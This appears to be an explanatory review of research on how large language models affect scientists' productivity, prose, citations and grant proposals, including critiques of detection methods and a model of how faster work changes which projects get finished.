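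The differences between groups make sense if LLMs mainly make it easier to write in English. A biologist in Seoul who used to spend three weeks on the English of each paper has more to gain than one in Boston.

### A rise that random flags can reproduce

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in how the original study dates adoption. Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, and a detector flags 20% of papers at random. The month before the first flag can't contain a flagged paper, so it averages 0.8 papers. Later months can contain flagged papers, so they average 1. The author's output seems to rise by 25% (1 / 0.8), even though the author's posting rate hasn't changed.

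Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv analysis. When they used the LLM detector to flag papers, output rose by about 43% after "adoption". It rose by about 35% when they flagged papers at random, and by about 45% when they flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find". Output rose by about 12% even when they applied the LLM detector to data from before ChatGPT's release.

The same flaw could explain part of the difference between groups. A detector that flags 10% of a group's papers at random produces a false rise of 11%, while one that flags 30% produces a false rise of 43%. Groups that use LLMs more will have a larger share of their papers flagged, so their output will seem to rise more even if LLMs don't increase anyone's output.

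In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the flaw is real but argue that it explains only part of the rise. Their detector flagged about 15% of papers, and flagging papers at random at that rate left a further rise of about 13% unexplained. They also identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and found that these authors' output rose by 17% to 25%, depending on the threshold, between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. A comparison that included future adopters among the controls gave a rise of about 7%, which they consider a lower bound. They found no rise when they applied the same methods to data from before ChatGPT.

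These estimates are more believable than the original 36% to 60%, but they don't show that LLMs caused the increase, because authors may turn to ChatGPT when they already have more to publish. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in both papers and don't claim to have solved it.

Preprints also don't have to pass peer review, but Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) studied journal articles, by 107,418 social and behavioural scientists, in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*. They classified authors as AI users if words typical of AI-generated text became more common in their titles and abstracts than before ChatGPT, and matched them with similar authors. AI users published 19% more than the comparison group in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Early-career researchers and those whose languages differ most from English gained the most.

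Help with writing alone probably doesn't explain a 72% rise in output, since social scientists also have to collect and analyse data. Some of these authors probably used LLMs for other tasks too, and some were probably becoming more productive for other reasons. The extra papers don't seem to have gone mainly to worse journals, since the average prestige of the journals where LLM users published rose by about 1%.

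### Complex prose and wider reading

Editors and reviewers have tended to treat sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex each abstract was, based on the length of its sentences and words. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of reaching a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same pattern.

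This doesn't mean LLMs make research worse. LLMs tend to write complex prose, so an abstract's complexity may partly reflect how much of it the LLM wrote. Authors who leave the whole abstract to ChatGPT may also have spent less time on the research. Whatever the explanation, reviewers can no longer rely on good prose to identify strong papers.

The study's evidence on reading is more encouraging. Microsoft added an LLM to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visits to arXiv from Bing and from Google before and after the change. Bing users began opening books 26% more often, and they also opened newer and less-cited papers. This comparison is less vulnerable to selection effects because Microsoft chose when to add the LLM. However, people keen on AI may have used Bing more afterwards.

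After adopting LLMs, authors cited 12% more books, and the median age of their references fell by about four and a half months. The works they cited were also slightly less popular than before. These changes are small, but they are some evidence against the fear that LLMs lead everyone to cite the same famous papers.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 69,209 papers in health informatics. LLM-assisted papers cited work on a wider range of topics than other recent papers did, but each covered fewer topics itself and lay closer to the centre of those topics on a numerical map. Citing a wider range of work doesn't necessarily mean doing broader research, because an LLM can easily add a reference from ecology to a paper on hospital records without changing what the paper studies.

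### Grant proposals

A grant proposal describes research that a scientist hasn't done yet, so it should reveal a change of direction earlier than a paper would. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied proposals to two US government agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields. Two large universities provided about 4,100 NIH and 1,600 NSF proposals from 2021 to 2025, including rejected ones. The study also used about 131,000 public summaries of funded projects.

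Times Higher Education's headline about the study, *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), overstates the evidence. Qian and colleagues measured what they call semantic distinctiveness by representing each proposal's abstract as a point in a numerical space and calculating its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They then ranked the distances within each year from 0 to 100.

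An original proposal can still rank low. A radical idea about breast cancer could rank low because NIH funds so much cancer research, and a routine survey of an obscure parasite could rank high. The team reduced this problem by comparing proposals by the same investigator and accounting for field and amount of money.

In these comparisons, abstracts with more signs of LLM use were closer to recently funded work at both agencies. When ranked by how much they differed from that work, abstracts at the 75th percentile of LLM use were about five places out of 100 lower than those at the 25th percentile for NSF awards, and about four places lower for NIH awards. These ranks can't show whether the whole pool of proposals has narrowed, because they are relative and would still average about 50 if every scientist moved towards the same topic.

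The same increase in LLM use was associated with a four-percentage-point higher chance of NIH funding. Funded NIH projects with more LLM use also produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but there was no clear increase in highly cited ones. At NSF, LLM use was not significantly associated with funding or the number of papers.

The advantage of LLM-heavy proposals at NIH would do little by itself to narrow what the agency funds. Suppose half of all proposals use LLMs heavily, have an average rank of 48 and succeed 24% of the time, while the other half have an average rank of 52 and succeed 20% of the time. The average funded proposal would then rank about 49.8, compared with 50 for all proposals. Any substantial narrowing would have to come from changes in what scientists propose.

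Nobody knows why the agencies differ. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian suggested that NIH reviewers may reward incremental, practical projects more, but called this speculation. The NSF sample of proposals was less than half the size of the NIH one, so the team could have missed a modest advantage at NSF. Sample size is less likely to explain the difference in papers, which the team measured across tens of thousands of awards at each agency. That difference remained when the team compared only biomedical projects.

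### Similar wording or similar ideas?

LLM-assisted proposals are less distinctive, and a test by Qian and colleagues provides good evidence that this isn't just because LLMs write in a similar style. They took abstracts from 2021, had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points, and then had it write a new abstract from those points. The wording changed substantially, but the average distance from earlier funded work barely changed.

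But an LLM can also go beyond wording and change how a scientist presents a project, without changing the research itself. For example, ChatGPT might suggest that a biologist who wants to study how bats hear open the proposal with hearing loss in older people, a topic NIH already funds. The abstract would then be more similar to those of earlier awards, but the biologist would still study bats. The rewriting test wouldn't detect this, because GPT-3.5 had to preserve the content of each abstract.

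Investigators may also use LLMs more for their safer proposals. Someone might write an ambitious proposal without AI and use ChatGPT to draft the renewal of an existing project. Comparing each investigator only with themselves doesn't remove this selection effect, which Qian and colleagues acknowledge.

When the team rebuilt its detector using Gemini instead of GPT-3.5, LLM use no longer had a significant association with distinctiveness, though the results with Claude and Llama were broadly consistent with the original. The team thinks the Gemini result differed because most applicants used ChatGPT at the time, which is plausible. Proposals with more LLM use were also no further from the investigator's own earlier proposals, so if LLMs are pulling scientists towards recently funded work, they seem to be doing so within each scientist's usual line of research.

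Papers show a similar mixture of repeated wording and ideas. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) compared about 26,000 papers in eight fields with samples of work from the preceding five years. The share of text that closely resembled a passage in the earlier papers averaged 0.43% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.34% in 2025. They excluded passages with five consecutive words in common, so the matches aren't simple copying.

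An LLM then judged which matching passages made essentially the same scientific point. It found 139 such pairs in 2025, compared with about 26 per year before 2021. But two papers can both state that warmer summers increase wildfire risk and then study different forests. The rise also began in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so LLMs can't have started it, though they may have accelerated it.

### When faster work changes which projects get finished

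LLMs could also change which projects are worth a scientist's time. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) model this choice mathematically in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*. They assume that LLMs save time, cost almost nothing and add no errors, so that any harm in the model comes from scientists' incentives rather than from faulty tools.

Each project begins with a discovery phase, after which the scientist learns how valuable the project is and either abandons it or develops it into a paper. Every paper needs some required work, such as making figures and formatting references. Optional work, such as more experiments or checks, makes the paper more valuable, but with diminishing returns. The scientist tries to produce as much value per month as possible over many projects.

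For example, suppose half of all projects are strong, worth 10 units, and half are weak, worth 3. Once the required work is done, one month of extra work captures 80% of a project's value and three months capture 90%. The table shows the best strategy as LLMs speed up different stages.

| Discovery | Required work | Speed of extra work | Best strategy | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | Normal | Publish only strong projects, thoroughly | 0.45 |
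| 6 months | 1 month | Normal | Publish all projects, quickly | 0.65 |
| 1 month | 1 month | Normal | Publish only strong projects, quickly | 2.00 |
| 6 months | 1 month | Three times faster | Publish all projects, but only strong ones thoroughly | 0.74 |

In the first row, two more months of extra work on a strong project add 1 unit, or 0.5 units a month. That is worthwhile when the scientist's time would otherwise produce 0.45 units a month. Once the required work takes one month instead of five, that time would otherwise produce 0.65 units a month, so it is better to publish quickly and start another project. Weak projects also become worth publishing, because each now takes only two months after discovery and yields 2.4 units.

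If LLMs then cut discovery to one month, the scientist can find a strong project so quickly that weak ones are no longer worth finishing. Duede and colleagues prove that, in general, faster discovery makes scientists more selective and reducing the required work makes them less selective. In both cases, scientists develop each paper less thoroughly.

Speeding up extra work has the opposite effect on thoroughness, as the last row shows. Its effect on selectivity depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish. The team's warning that LLMs will push scientists to do "more, less well" therefore depends on LLMs mainly speeding up the other stages. That assumption may be wrong for coding agents. In Anthropic's trial, social scientists with free access used AI more for robustness checks, a typical kind of extra work.

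Filimonovic and colleagues' results on journals also fit the warning only partly. Among the journals a user published in each year, the prestige of the highest-ranked rose by 5% and that of the lowest-ranked fell by 3%. Publishing more papers tends to widen this range by chance, but the rise at the top remained after the team accounted for the number of papers. If users were only rushing out weaker work, their best papers shouldn't have reached better journals.

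The model suggests how LLMs could change which results reach other scientists. An experiment that finds no effect often does little for its author's career. More of these results should get published if LLMs mainly make papers easier to write, but more will go unpublished if LLMs mainly help scientists find promising projects. The model doesn't include research topics, so it can't predict whether scientists will change subjects.

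### Volume, style and direction

The output studies measure volume, which can rise even if topics stay the same. Filimonovic and colleagues have the titles and abstracts to check whether users' topics changed after 2022, and whether they changed more than the comparison group's.

Changes in vocabulary are even weaker evidence about the direction of research. Bekkerman and colleagues found about a thousand words whose use changed after 2022, but little change in the range of topics in most fields. Word-based detection also can't distinguish a paper whose research question came from ChatGPT from one where ChatGPT only corrected the grammar.

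The grant study is the best of the three kinds of evidence, because it measures what scientists planned to do and compares each scientist with themselves. It suggests a small move towards recently funded work, in content as well as wording, but it can't separate an LLM's influence from a scientist's decision to use one for safer proposals. A university could separate the two with a randomised trial, giving some applicants an LLM that helps only with language and others one that also suggests aims. Experts who don't know which LLM each applicant had would then compare the proposed experiments.
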